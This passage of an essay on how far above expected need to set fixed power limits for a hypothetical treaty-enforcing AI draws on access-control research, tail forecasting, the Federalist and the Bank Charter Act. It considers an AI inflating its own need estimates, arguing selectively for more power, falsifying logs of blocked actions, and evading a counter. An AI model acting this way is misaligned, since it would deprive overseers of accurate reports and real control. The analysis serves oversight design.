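# How far above expected need to set the fixed limits on an AI that enforces rules

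## What the ceiling, the purpose test and the margin are

An enforcing AI is an AI system with authority to make others comply with an agreed set of rules. No such system exists, but the idea comes up in recent writing on how states could hold one another to treaties. It raises the old constitutional problem of how much power to give an officer whose future work nobody can foresee exactly.

The mandate is the document that grants the AI its power, and the drafters are the people who write it. The mandates considered here have two layers, a permission ceiling and a purpose test. The permission ceiling is a fixed limit on the kind or amount of power the AI may use, which a machine can check without judging anybody's motives. The purpose test requires each use of power to serve a stated end. To set the ceiling, the drafters need to forecast the power the AI will legitimately use, which is its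 expected need. The margin is the distance from that forecast up to the ceiling, and the drafters have to decide how large to make it.

### Proposals for an enforcing AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) briefly describe AIs that enforce treaties, which they call "treaty bots". The paper is about the hard decisions that would follow if AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade, and one technology it foresees is a way to make binding commitments. Two states could verifiably bind their own automated armed forces to a treaty, or they could have third-party treaty bots verifiably enforce it, which is hard to arrange in international relations today. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the ways particular values could become locked in. They warn that such an agreement could persist indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret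 it, and a badly chosen ceiling would persist with it.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arrives at an AI enforcer by a different argument. In its account, leaders will already trust AIs to run critical functions, and those AIs will make the deals between states and may end up enforcing the rules too. The post's author is unsure whether AIs could construct such deals, but thinks leaders need not trust them absolutely, since an agreement only has to be better than the alternative. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, is about agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty. Such agents limit their own conduct, whereas an enforcing AI needs a ceiling because it coerces other people.

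The most exact definition comes from Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, who asks whether theories of government survive when the governor is far more capable than the governed. Rost calls an arrangement "bounded superintelligent authority" if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. An artificial system holds a defined role in a governance structure with several levels, and its cognitive capabilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of matters relevant to governing.
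2. The constitution confines its authority to a specified domain. Rost's examples are resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risk and verifying compliance with a treaty.
3. Lower institutions (national, regional, local) keep full authority over every domain that they have not explicitly delegated.
4. The constitution gives human institutions the means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
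5. The arrangement needs reauthorisation at regular intervals.

Rost does not propose an implementation or claim that one is feasible or desirable, and goes on to find serious failures in the arrangement, including domination. An enforcing AI need not meet the first condition, since a system of ordinary competence raises the problem of the ceiling if it has enough under its control. The second condition requires a boundary but does not specify where it should lie, and deciding that is the drafters' whole difficulty. The fourth and fifth conditions make that difficulty bearable because, unlike the makers of an irrevocable treaty bot, drafters who can revise a mandate can correct the first figure if it is somewhat wrong.

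Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, reasoning that no governance framework would help if it didn't. A ceiling offers some protection if that assumption is false, but only if it physically prevents the AI from exceeding it. Rost notes that constitutional bounds need enforcement against an agent capable of circumventing them. A limit built into equipment the AI cannot alter is stronger than one it only promises to respect.

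### An invented example

Suppose a group of states has banned very large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents one draft treaty in this area, for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, and takes some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The enforcer described below is invented.

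When this AI finds a run that the treaty bans, it may cut the power to the data centre and keep the site shut until the run has permanently ended. It may do nothing else to anyone. The purpose test requires each closure to serve to stop a banned run. The ceiling is the maximum number of sites that the AI may keep shut at once.

The ceiling limits how many sites the AI can keep closed at one time, so if it reopens one, it may close another. The count is crude because it ignores the size of each site and the length of each closure. But a machine can read the count from the circuit breakers, and it leaves no room for legal dispute.

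The expected need is the drafters' median forecast of the yearly peak, which is the highest number of sites that the AI will have legitimate reason to hold shut at the same time during the year. They forecast the peak because the ceiling constrains the AI only when many closures coincide.

### Why the mandate has two layers

Republican Rome had a mandate of this type. As Rost tells it, the Senate could appoint a dictator in an extreme emergency and give him full authority, provided that he served no more than six months and preserved the existing constitutional order. The time limit was easy to check, but deciding whether he had preserved the constitution took judgement. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, with most of his six months left. Rost adds that the office worked because the dictator lived among people who could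 punish him for overstaying. An AI does not live among people who could punish it in this way, so restraining it depends more on the written limits.

A ceiling is not enough on its own because it applies regardless of motive. If the AI shuts one site to stop a banned run and another to do a favour for the owner's competitor, each closure adds one to the count, and only a purpose test can distinguish them.

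The purpose test is not enough on its own, because people can argue about purposes. Suppose the AI shuts a site where no banned run is under way, on the ground that the operator was about to start one. Whether that serves the treaty or is a plain abuse may be disputed, and the AI itself may be the most skilful advocate in the dispute. Rost makes the general point that complex problems are hard to divide cleanly into jurisdictions, and that an agent able to trace the connections between them has a standing incentive to widen its remit in the name of coordination. Software has a similar difficulty. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of defect. A memory error crashes the program, so it can be recognised as a defect without knowing what anyone intended, whereas one user being able to read another's record is a defect only relative to a policy that the code never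 states. Overreach by an enforcing AI would be a defect of the second kind.

Computer security has long used both ceilings and purpose tests. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. It also defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which allows for human judgement about whether they need it. Current AI agents, programs that call other software on a user's behalf, can also hold a power without having good reason to use it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital pass that a service accepts, and still lack delegated authority for the request it is making.

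The drafters need a ceiling because the purpose test can fail, and they need the purpose test because they cannot list in advance every closure the AI will ever need. A generous ceiling therefore does less harm when the purpose test is more reliable.

Ceilings come in two types. A ceiling on kind sets which powers the AI has. The AI in the example may cut power, but it may not seize hardware, read files or detain anybody. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults" for limits of this type, which means listing what the system may do and refusing everything else. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed while everything seems normal.

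A ceiling on amount limits how much, how many or how long. The Roman six-month limit was one, and so is a limit on the number of sites held shut. A machine can check a ceiling on kind by looking at a single action, but a ceiling on amount requires a running total. The same closure may be lawful on Monday and unlawful on Tuesday if three others have happened in between. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and named two main unresolved gaps in how today's agents get their authority: enforcement at the moment of action, and "aggregation bounds", which are limits that apply to actions taken together.

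### Floor, ceiling and liveness

The margin has an exact meaning, and the clearest statement of it comes from access control, the part of computer security that decides who may do what. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, define three checks on a set of access rules, which they needed in order to test whether language models write such rules correctly. Let P be the set of actions that the rules permit, and let D be the range of actions under examination. Then, with the letters slightly changed:

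- **Ceiling:** P ∩ D ⊆ U. Nothing that the rules permit lies outside the bound U.
- **Floor:** L ∩ D ⊆ P. The rules permit everything in L, the set of required actions.
- **Liveness:** P ∩ W ∩ D ≠ ∅. The rules permit at least one action in W, a set of actions that would each keep some necessary piece of work possible.

Vatsa and colleagues illustrate floors and ceilings with a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. One floor is that a member of the album's band can download any track not under embargo. The ceiling is that only band members and the producer can download tracks, and only those not under embargo. A program can then compare the sets of requests as logical formulas, which covers every possible request and not just a sample. When the researchers deliberately deleted the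 embargo rule, the program found the breach and returned an example in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

A ceiling alone is a poor specification because rules that permit nothing satisfy any ceiling. An enforcing AI that is not allowed to shut any sites will never exceed its powers, but it will also never enforce its treaty. The floor check catches this problem. Liveness is a weaker requirement than the floor check, and is useful when the drafters know that some action of a certain type must be possible but cannot say which one.

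Put the ceiling and the floor together, within a single range of actions, and the result is

L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

The margin is the set of actions in U but not in L, which nobody has required or ruled out. In the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, the margin disappears only when the requirements list every way in which someone may gain access, because the system then sets L equal to U. If the requirements do not specify whether the list is complete, the system has to refer the question to a reviewer.

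For the data centres, each set is a run of numbers. If, for illustration, expected need is three sites and the ceiling is five, then L is {0, 1, 2, 3}, U is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the margin is {4, 5}, or two further closures (five minus three). The fixed limit is U, and the AI may go up to it if the purpose test allows.

The analogy is imperfect because the musician's floor is a written requirement, while the floor of an enforcing AI is a forecast. In a bad year, the real need may exceed the forecast, or even the ceiling. Mechanical checking can establish whether the AI stayed under five, but not whether the drafters were right to set the limit there. Vatsa and colleagues say of their own guarantee that a verified policy matches an organisation's intent only to the extent that the target does.

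### Least privilege, and why it yields no figure

In computer security, the ideal margin is zero. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Four decades later, Levchenko (2017) was still showing the original page to computer security students in *Principles*.

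All three reasons apply even more strongly to an enforcing AI, since its errors would black out buildings. But nobody can determine what is "necessary to complete the job" without knowing what the job will take, and even for ordinary software, people often don't know. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most cited problem. The need for enforcement is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many parties cheat, whether they cheat at the same time, and what they think the AI can do about it.

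With a margin of zero, the ceiling in the example would equal the median yearly peak, and the real peak could exceed it in as many as half of all years. The AI would then run short of lawful power about every second year, even if the forecast was entirely correct. A ceiling high enough for every conceivable year avoids this, but it isn't least privilege. The drafters might instead grant power closure by closure, as the need arises, which would nominally satisfy least privilege. But the limit would then depend entirely on whoever judges the need, which amounts to the purpose test. Under uncertainty, then, least privilege favors a low ceiling but doesn't determine how low it should be.

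If the ceiling is close to expected need, the AI will lack the legal power to stop banned runs it can plainly see in a year of unusually heavy cheating. A ceiling far above expected need will give the AI more power to shut down data centres in every ordinary year than its legitimate tasks require, with only a disputable purpose test to prevent misuse.

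## Forecast what the enforcer will legitimately need

The margin is added to a forecast of what the AI will legitimately need. Drafters can make this forecast by listing the AI's tasks, extrapolating from a log of past use, or writing scenarios. Administrators of computer systems routinely use task lists and logs, and researchers have measured how often both produce errors. These errors are either over-privilege (holding permissions that legitimate work does not need) or under-privilege (lacking permissions that it does need).

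### Listing the tasks

The drafters list every job that the mandate gives the AI, divide each job into steps, and note the power that each step takes. These powers become the ceiling on the kinds of power the AI may have. In the data-centre example, the AI has to find a banned run, cut the power, keep it off, establish that the run has permanently ended, and restore the supply. The list reveals a gap, because the AI is not allowed to read files and so cannot establish for itself that a run has ended. Unless human inspectors certify that the run has ended, the AI will never have grounds to reopen a site, and closed sites will accumulate towards the ceiling on closures for reasons unrelated to cheating.

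*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well models can identify the permissions an office task needs. It used 600 written requests at an invented company with six departments, each labelled with the minimum set it required out of 15 permissions. On the 100 requests held back for testing, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, granted at least one unneeded permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a needed one in 11%. For a much smaller model that Noyan trained on the other 500 requests, the figures were 23% and 21%. Neither model, at any setting, met the standard for real use that Noyan had set in advance, which required, among other things, that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission.

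Three of the 15 permissions accounted for 58% of the trained model's over-grants, while its omissions were spread almost evenly over twelve. A reviewer can therefore catch much of the excess by closely checking a few broad permissions, but would have to check most of the permissions to find what is missing. The test conditions were also easy, since the requests were short and a company policy determined the right answer.

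Even when an operation is fixed and known, the permissions it needs may not be obvious. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* covers 707 operations in five of Amazon's cloud services. Finding the smallest set of permissions for each operation required experimenting on the system from outside, and the paper describes some of the results as surprising and some as alarming.

Drafters can test a list of powers for both unnecessary and missing ones. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that removes a listed permission and runs the task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission was unnecessary, at least for that task. In *Permission Denied* (2026), researchers replay known solutions under a strict policy to find tasks that the policy makes impossible. For an enforcing AI, people could similarly rehearse a banned run and its closure using only the listed powers.

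Neither test will find a task that nobody thought to list. A list of tasks also shows which kinds of power the AI needs without showing how much. For example, it can establish that the AI must be able to shut a site, but not whether it will have to shut four sites at once or forty.

### Learning from a log

Where a role has a history, the record of what its holders did may be a better guide than anyone's description of the job. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, defined the task as a balance between over-privilege and the effort of correcting under-privilege. Their follow-up, *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (2019), treats every access policy as a prediction about who will need what. A program reads the log for an observation period and writes a policy from it. The researchers then score the policy against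 the period that follows, using two rates:

- **Needed permissions granted** = TP / (TP + FN), where TP counts the later actions that the policy would have allowed and FN those it would have refused.
- **Unneeded permissions granted** = FP / (FP + TN), where FP counts the possible actions that the policy allowed but nobody took, and TN those that it refused and nobody took.

A perfect policy scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second. The data covered 4.7 million actions by 38 people over 16 months at a software company that let its users do everything.

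The simplest method grants each person exactly what that person did during the observation period. The only setting is the length of the log, which Sanders and Yue varied from 3 days to 120. A longer log contains more distinct actions, so the policy grants more of what people will need and also more of what they won't. Their own method, which uses patterns such as which kinds of user do which kinds of thing from where, partly avoided this trade-off. With 30 days of log, it granted more needed permissions than plain copying did with 120, and fewer unneeded ones than copying did with 3. Some understanding of why people use a power seems to improve the forecast more than months of extra records do.

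Still, somebody has to choose how much weight the method gives to over-privilege relative to under-privilege, because the right weight cannot be determined from the log. The choice greatly affects how much is granted. As the weight varied from a tenth to ten, the share of unneeded permissions granted ranged from 5% to 99.8%.

A short log can leave out needs that arise rarely. The average active user at this company performed about 66 distinct actions in the first month and about 168 over all 16 months. *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020), a patent application, suggests observing people for long enough to complete the tasks that need the privileges, which might take a single day. But the most important task for an enforcing AI may arise only once in a generation.

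A related mistake is to assume that an unused power is unneeded. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies* assumes that a policy should allow an application only the privileges it has been seen to use over some period, such as 90 days. That is sensible for a web application, but it would remove an emergency power after the first such period without an emergency.

If a ceiling on amount is set at the highest yearly peak on record, which is the obvious rule, the chance that next year's peak exceeds it is 1/(n + 1) after n years of records, or slightly less because whole numbers can tie. This assumes that the years are alike and independent, so next year's peak is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. With ten years of records, the chance is about 1 in 11. Reducing it to 1 in 100 takes 99 years of records, which is too long to assume that data centres will stay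 alike.

One encouraging result in the cloud data probably doesn't carry over to an enforcing AI. Sanders and Yue left out the actions of automated accounts because these were so consistent that a policy copied straight from the log fitted them well. Those accounts were predictable because their work was repetitive. An enforcing AI is also automated, but its workload depends on what cheats decide to do.

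Once a ceiling is in force, the log also understates need. If the AI needs to shut nine sites but may shut only five, the log will show five closures. The company in the study allowed everything, so its log recorded all that its users wanted to do. Drafters who hope to learn from experience should require the AI to log each closure that the ceiling prevented, and should have someone check those entries, since the AI could add false ones.

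### Scenarios for a role with no history

A new enforcer has no log, so the drafters have to imagine the years it might face. They list the events that could require many closures at once, and estimate each event's yearly probability and the number of sites involved. In an invented example, 95% of years are ordinary and peak at ten sites or fewer. In 4% of years, somebody leaks a training method that makes banned runs feasible for many more operators, and the peak is 25 sites. In the remaining 1%, a large state repudiates the treaty and starts runs at 60 sites.

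The exercise is useful because it makes the drafters look for common causes. Suppose they instead forecast each site separately, and each of a hundred data centres has an independent 4% chance of hosting a banned run at the worst moment of the year. The median number of banned runs is then four. Under the binomial distribution, the 99th percentile (the level that 99 years in 100 do not exceed) is nine, and the 99.9th is eleven. On that reasoning, a ceiling of eleven closures would be enough in 999 years out of 1,000. But the leak alone would require more than twice as many, because it would tempt many operators at once.

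Scenarios leave out whatever their writers fail to imagine, and the probabilities assigned to them are uncertain. If the annual chance of repudiation is 3% rather than 1%, the need for 60 closures goes from once a century to about once in 33 years, and the drafters have no record they could use to determine which figure is right. The people who supply the numbers also have interests. A state that expects the rules to be enforced against it will find the worst scenarios far-fetched.

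### Why the rare peak matters more than the average

The average number of sites shut is nearly useless for setting the limit. An AI that keeps four sites shut throughout March and none for the rest of the year averages a third of a site, but it needs a limit of at least four.

Even the typical peak leaves most of the question open. Suppose the drafters settle on an expected need (the median yearly peak) of four sites. Two invented distributions share this median. In the first, a lognormal, the logarithm of the yearly peak follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.8. Its percentiles are 4 × e^(0.8z), where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve, 2.326 for the 99th percentile and 3.090 for the 99.9th:

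- **99th percentile:** 4 × e^1.861 = 4 × 6.43 ≈ 26 sites
- **99.9th percentile:** 4 × e^2.472 = 4 × 11.85 ≈ 47 sites

The second is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, in which the chance that the peak exceeds x is (m/x)^1.5 for any x above a minimum m. Each doubling of x divides that chance by about 2.8, however large x already is. A median of four requires (m/4)^1.5 = 0.5, which gives m = 4/2^(2/3) ≈ 2.52. Then:

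- **99th percentile:** 2.52 × 100^(2/3) = 2.52 × 21.54 ≈ 54 sites
- **99.9th percentile:** 2.52 × 1000^(2/3) = 2.52 × 100 ≈ 252 sites

| Yearly peak exceeded in | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year in 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 year in 20 | 15 | 19 |
| 1 year in 100 | 26 | 54 |
| 1 year in 1,000 | 47 | 252 |

The lognormal and Pareto forecasts are nearly the same up to the one-in-ten year. But drafters who want a ceiling that holds in 99 years out of 100 need a margin of 22 sites under the lognormal (26 minus 4) and 50 under the Pareto. For 999 years in 1,000, the margins are 43 and 248. The expected need is the same under both, so the difference in margin comes from the assumed tail.

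Waiting for data does not help much. A peak above 20 sites has a yearly chance of 2.2% under the lognormal and 4.5% under the Pareto, so the chance of seeing none in twenty years is about 64% and 40% respectively. Twenty years without such a peak is therefore weak evidence for the lognormal, which has the thinner tail. Drafters who assume the lognormal and set the ceiling at 47 would expect need to exceed it once in a thousand years, but if the Pareto is correct, need will exceed it about once in 80 years.

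The common rule of thumb of taking the average plus a few standard deviations also fails here. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 2 has no finite standard deviation, so the figure computed from the records doesn't converge as more years are added, and one extreme year can multiply it.

The AI cannot need to shut more sites than exist. If only 120 data centres could host a banned run, need cannot exceed 120 and the figure of 252 is meaningless. Below that bound, the drafters have to judge how likely large peaks are by considering what leads operators to cheat. Large peaks are unlikely if operators decide separately, as in the binomial case, but much more likely if one operator's success encourages the next.

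### Demand that responds to the ceiling

Cheats who know the limit can create need on purpose to exhaust it, whereas the forecast so far has treated need as uncertain but unaffected by the limit. Suppose everyone knows that the AI can hold at most 26 sites shut, and it already holds four shut for good reasons. A state that wants one banned run to succeed can start 22 others as decoys. Once the AI has shut those down, it can't lawfully stop the run that matters.

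Write C for the ceiling, n for the closures already in place, c for the cost of a decoy, and v for the value of a run that nobody can stop. The plan pays whenever

v > c × (C − n).

A decoy has to be real enough to justify a closure, but its owner stops paying for electricity when the AI cuts the power, so c may be modest. The AI can reopen a decoy site to free a place, but then the decoy run can start again. Once the count reaches 26, every further banned run goes unpunished, including runs by operators who paid for no decoys. Legitimate need therefore tends to jump to just above the ceiling, wherever the drafters set it.

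A higher ceiling increases the resources needed to exhaust it, in direct proportion to the number of closures left. It may also reduce ordinary cheating, since an operator who expects the AI to have a closure to spare has less reason to cheat. Need therefore depends on the ceiling, and may be lower under a ceiling of 60 than under one of 26. Drafters should forecast separately for each ceiling they are considering, and be wary of using a log from an old ceiling to forecast need under a new one.

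Noyan tested an access control system in which a model reads the description of a task and predicts which permissions the task needs. Noyan concedes that an attacker who can tamper with the description can obtain excessive permissions, because the model will grant whatever the false description calls for. Any estimate of need can be manipulated this way if an adversary can write its inputs.

### Letting an AI estimate its own needs

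Letting the AI make the forecast is risky, even though it may know the work better than the drafters and could revise the estimate daily. An AI that wants more power than it should have would inflate the estimate. More basically, tests of current models suggest that they draw permission boundaries badly even with no evident motive to cheat.

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, built AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. Given an instruction and a description of the machine, the model must list which files the task needs to read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct answers, and programs test whether the task can succeed under the permissions the model listed and whether an attack can. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that it never used, some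 of them sensitive. Drafters can't correct such a list by scaling it up or down, because it is wrong in both directions. More reasoning time did not help, and only made each model more consistent in its own way of failing, whether too broad or too tight.

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on what should be an easier problem. In the RAISE experiment, a written requirement stated who must have access and who must not, so the models did not have to infer the need. They had one attempt to translate each requirement into formal rules, and the researchers tested those rules with their ceiling, floor and liveness checks. Over 375 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra satisfied every check in 33.6% and Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%. Nearly all the rules were grammatically valid, so the errors were in what the rules allowed.

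Ceiling checks failed most often, at 35.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 39.6% for Claude Opus 5. Checks for excessive strictness failed at 20.3% and 12.4%, respectively. A typical trap is a requirement that finance managers may issue payments only in business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the company network. It seems natural to write the network exception as a separate rule, but that rule would also lift the business-hours restriction and let managers on the network issue payments at midnight. Emergency powers consist largely of exceptions, so this weakness is worrying.

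The scores depend on checks written by an automated pipeline, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so some "failures" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous requirement. The models also improve considerably with help. A small model that the researchers had trained went from 42.9% to 64.0% success when it was given its failed checks and examples of requests it had decided wrongly. Telling it only that it had failed added about two points. After training on 1,024 verified cases from a single invented organisation, the same model solved 95% of new ones. An enforcing AI would have no such verified cases when it starts. The dataset also excludes rules that depend on history or on totals across the system, such as a limit on the number of sites held shut. So neither AuthBench nor RAISE tests whether a model can forecast an amount or its 99th percentile.

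Splitting the work into steps looks more promising. Yan and colleagues got better policies by having the model first walk through the task and list everything it might need, then audit each entry. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had been too tight, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. Drafters could also give the audit to people or to a different system. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, set a "sufficient-authority envelope" for each task in advance and trained a small model with a penalty for exceeding it. Safe completion of new tasks rose from 64% to 98% in the best of three training runs, while the other two reached about 86% on a smaller test set. A model can evidently learn to stay within a limit, but the researchers set the limit here.

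*AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent built on the same separation. Its controller may request a further power that it infers would help, but only from a set that somebody else has defined. For an enforcing AI, this would mean letting it propose tasks and scenarios that the drafters have missed, including ones that support a higher ceiling, but accepting its figures only if people can rebuild them from evidence that the AI did not supply. The drafters should still choose the tail themselves. Twenty years of records could not settle that choice, so an AI seeking a margin of 50 rather than 22 could argue for the Pareto tail without saying anything false.

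## Count the cost of a ceiling that is too low

Suppose the drafters trust the lognormal forecast and set the ceiling at its 99th percentile, 26 sites. If that forecast is right, need exceeds the ceiling about once a century, and the average shortfall in such a year is about nine sites. If the Pareto forecast is right, need exceeds the ceiling about three times a century, and the average shortfall in those years is 52 sites. This comes from the formula C/(a − 1), where C is the ceiling and a is the Pareto exponent, which gives 26/0.5. The average shortfall drops to about 28 sites if only 120 data centres could host a banned run.

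The harm from each missed closure depends on the treaty. If one completed training run could cause the catastrophe that the treaty exists to prevent, the first missed closure is nearly as harmful as the fiftieth. There is also an old argument in political theory that people in an emergency will break a limit that is too low, and that breaking it once weakens all the other limits.

### The argument in Machiavelli and the *Federalist*

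In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli argues that republics act slowly because their councils and magistrates need one another's agreement, and an urgent danger may not leave time for that. A republic whose laws include no faster procedure must either obey them and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may work, but it sets a bad example, because people who get used to breaking laws for good ends will later use the same excuse for bad ones. He recommends granting emergency power in advance, as Rome did with its dictator.

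The dictator had a time limit, had to preserve the constitution, and could act only against the danger that had prompted his appointment. Within those limits he could decide without consultation and punish without appeal. Machiavelli blamed Rome's later tyranny on citizens who held command for too long. His argument therefore supports a high ceiling on the dictator's power, with strict limits on how long he holds it and what kinds of action he may take.

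Hamilton (1787) went further in *The Federalist 23*, one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. He argued that the powers needed for common defence should have no limit, because nobody can foresee how large or varied national emergencies will be, and that whoever has the job must have the means to do it. In *Federalist 34* he called it fallacious to base the size of a power on an estimate of "immediate necessities". By that reasoning, any ceiling set close to expected need would be a mistake.

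In *Federalist 25*, Hamilton opposed a ban on standing armies in peacetime. He argued that wise politicians are wary of restrictions a government cannot observe, because each breach, even a necessary one, reduces rulers' respect for the constitution and sets a precedent for others with a weaker excuse. He cited Pennsylvania, whose Bill of Rights said the state ought not to keep a standing army in peacetime, but which raised troops in peacetime anyway to deal with disorder in one or two counties. He also cited Sparta, which allowed nobody to serve twice as admiral. When its allies demanded Lysander back after a defeat, the Spartans gave him the real command and the title of vice-admiral.

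Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 41* that a constitution cannot sensibly limit the force needed for defence unless it can also limit the force of attackers. He warned that a country in danger would break such a limit to preserve itself, and that each of these "necessary usurpations" would lead to unnecessary ones. Yet he also called a standing army dangerous, and he praised the rule that Congress could not fund one for more than two years at a time. Like Machiavelli, he preferred to limit how long a power lasted when it might have to be large.

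Hamilton and Madison make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a low ceiling blocks necessary uses of power. This is true by definition whenever legitimate need exceeds the ceiling, so the open question is how much harm it does. The second is that breaking one limit makes the others easier to break. That is a prediction about how people behave, and the *Federalist* offers little proof of it. Pennsylvania and Sparta show people ignoring or evading an inconvenient rule, but Hamilton names no later breach that either episode made easier. He and Madison were also campaigning for a stronger government.

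Lysander's case is still a useful warning, because the Spartans kept to the letter of their rule. If 26 closures are too few, the member states might have the AI "suspend" further sites by a method the counter does not register, so that 40 sites are out of action while the count stays at 26.

### The Bank Charter Act 1844

The legal limit on Bank of England notes is a better test of both claims, because it was a number and governments suspended it three times in 19 years. Under the *Bank Charter Act 1844*, the Bank could issue £14 million of notes backed by securities, and had to back any further notes with gold or a limited amount of silver. Anyone could use the Bank's weekly published account to check whether it was within the limit, without asking why it wanted the notes, so this was a permission ceiling. The Act allowed an increase only when another bank stopped issuing its own notes.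 The Crown could then let the Bank of England raise its limit by up to two-thirds of that bank's authorised issue.

Parliament did not include a breach clause for emergencies. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one member complained about this while the bill was going through. He had understood the prime minister, Robert Peel, to say that three ministers would have power to raise the limit in case of need, but then found that Peel had left this power out. He would have been satisfied with a power to raise it by up to £2.5 million, about 18% of the limit. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, supporters of the Act recognised that it might restrict the Bank in a crisis, but they expected the limit to prevent crises.

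In 1847 corn prices fell, firms that had speculated on high prices failed, and frightened lenders wanted Bank of England notes. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, explain how the limit made the panic worse. The department that lent to the public had its own reserve of notes, which could run out even while the Bank held enough gold, and the Act prohibited it from printing unbacked ones. As the reserve fell, people rushed to get notes while they could. According to Chest of Books' *Bank Notes Part 9*, a reprint from an old banking manual, the Bank had £8.3 million in bullion on 23 October but a reserve of less than £2 million.

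Two days later the prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank's governors, allowing the Bank to exceed the limit and promising to ask Parliament for an indemnity if it broke the law. The panic eased at once, and the Bank never had to exceed the limit. A month later the chancellor told the Commons that the Bank had not even applied for the increase that the Act allowed (Hansard, 26 November 1847).

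Bank Underground's *The Nightmare before Christmas* (2016) recounts that in November 1857 the reserve fell by nearly 90%, to £581,000, although the Bank had raised its interest rate to 10%. The government sent a second letter on 12 November, and this time the Bank did issue notes beyond the limit. In 1866 the collapse of Overend Gurney, a large financial firm, caused a third panic. Bank Underground's *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (2016) describes how the governors asked the chancellor for permission to issue unbacked notes, received it, and did not use it. Fulmer reports that the Bank lent about £10 million in the first week, more than doubling its usual lending, and that the announcement of the permission calmed the market immediately.

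The Bank therefore exceeded its limit in only one of the three crises. But much of the harm came before the letters, when the fear of running out increased the demand for notes, so the size of the breaches makes the ceiling look closer to right than it was. Liberty Street Economics adds that in April and October 1847 the Act caused the Bank to tighten credit as its gold drained away. *The Bank of England as lender of last resort* shows from the Bank's daily ledgers that it lent freely during these crises, which limited the harm.

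The evidence on precedent is mixed. Shakinovsky points out in *The 1857 Financial Crisis and the Suspension of the 1844 Bank Act* that the Act was meant to prevent crises, yet the 1857 suspension was its second in ten years. Huang and Thomas say that suspension became a regular response, and that in 1878 and 1890 the expectation of it was probably enough to calm the market. So the first breach made later ones easier. However, each letter was a response to a real panic, whereas Hamilton feared breaches that were not necessary.

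The limit remained law for decades. It still restrained the Bank in ordinary times, but in a panic people expected ministers to waive it. An annotated text of the *Bank Charter Act 1844* shows that in 1928 Parliament repealed the section allowing increases, and in 1939 the section obliging the Bank to exchange notes for gold.

Improvising the waiver in the middle of a panic also made its conditions hard to enforce. The 1847 letter required that the Bank make no lasting profit from the suspension, but Huang and Thomas found no evidence that it ever handed such profits to the government, and its dividends typically rose after each crisis.

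The letters' calming effect would only partly carry over to an enforcing AI. Many people wanted banknotes because they feared the notes would run out, so a promise of more removed their reason for wanting them. Someone who starts a banned training run usually wants the model itself. A credible promise to raise the ceiling would discourage states from starting decoy runs to exhaust it, but would do less to deter operators who cheat for other reasons.

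### Coding agents with fewer permissions

The evidence from Rome and London concerns people. *Permission Denied* introduces Boundary-Bench, a test that measures what happens when AI agents lack permissions. The tests covered 12 coding agents, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 89 command-line tasks. Accomplish AI, whose staff wrote the paper, paid for them.

Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave it administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk, and the middle one removed the administrator rights. The strictest also restricted it to a list of approved internet domains and let it write to only a few directories. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents discovered them only when an action failed.

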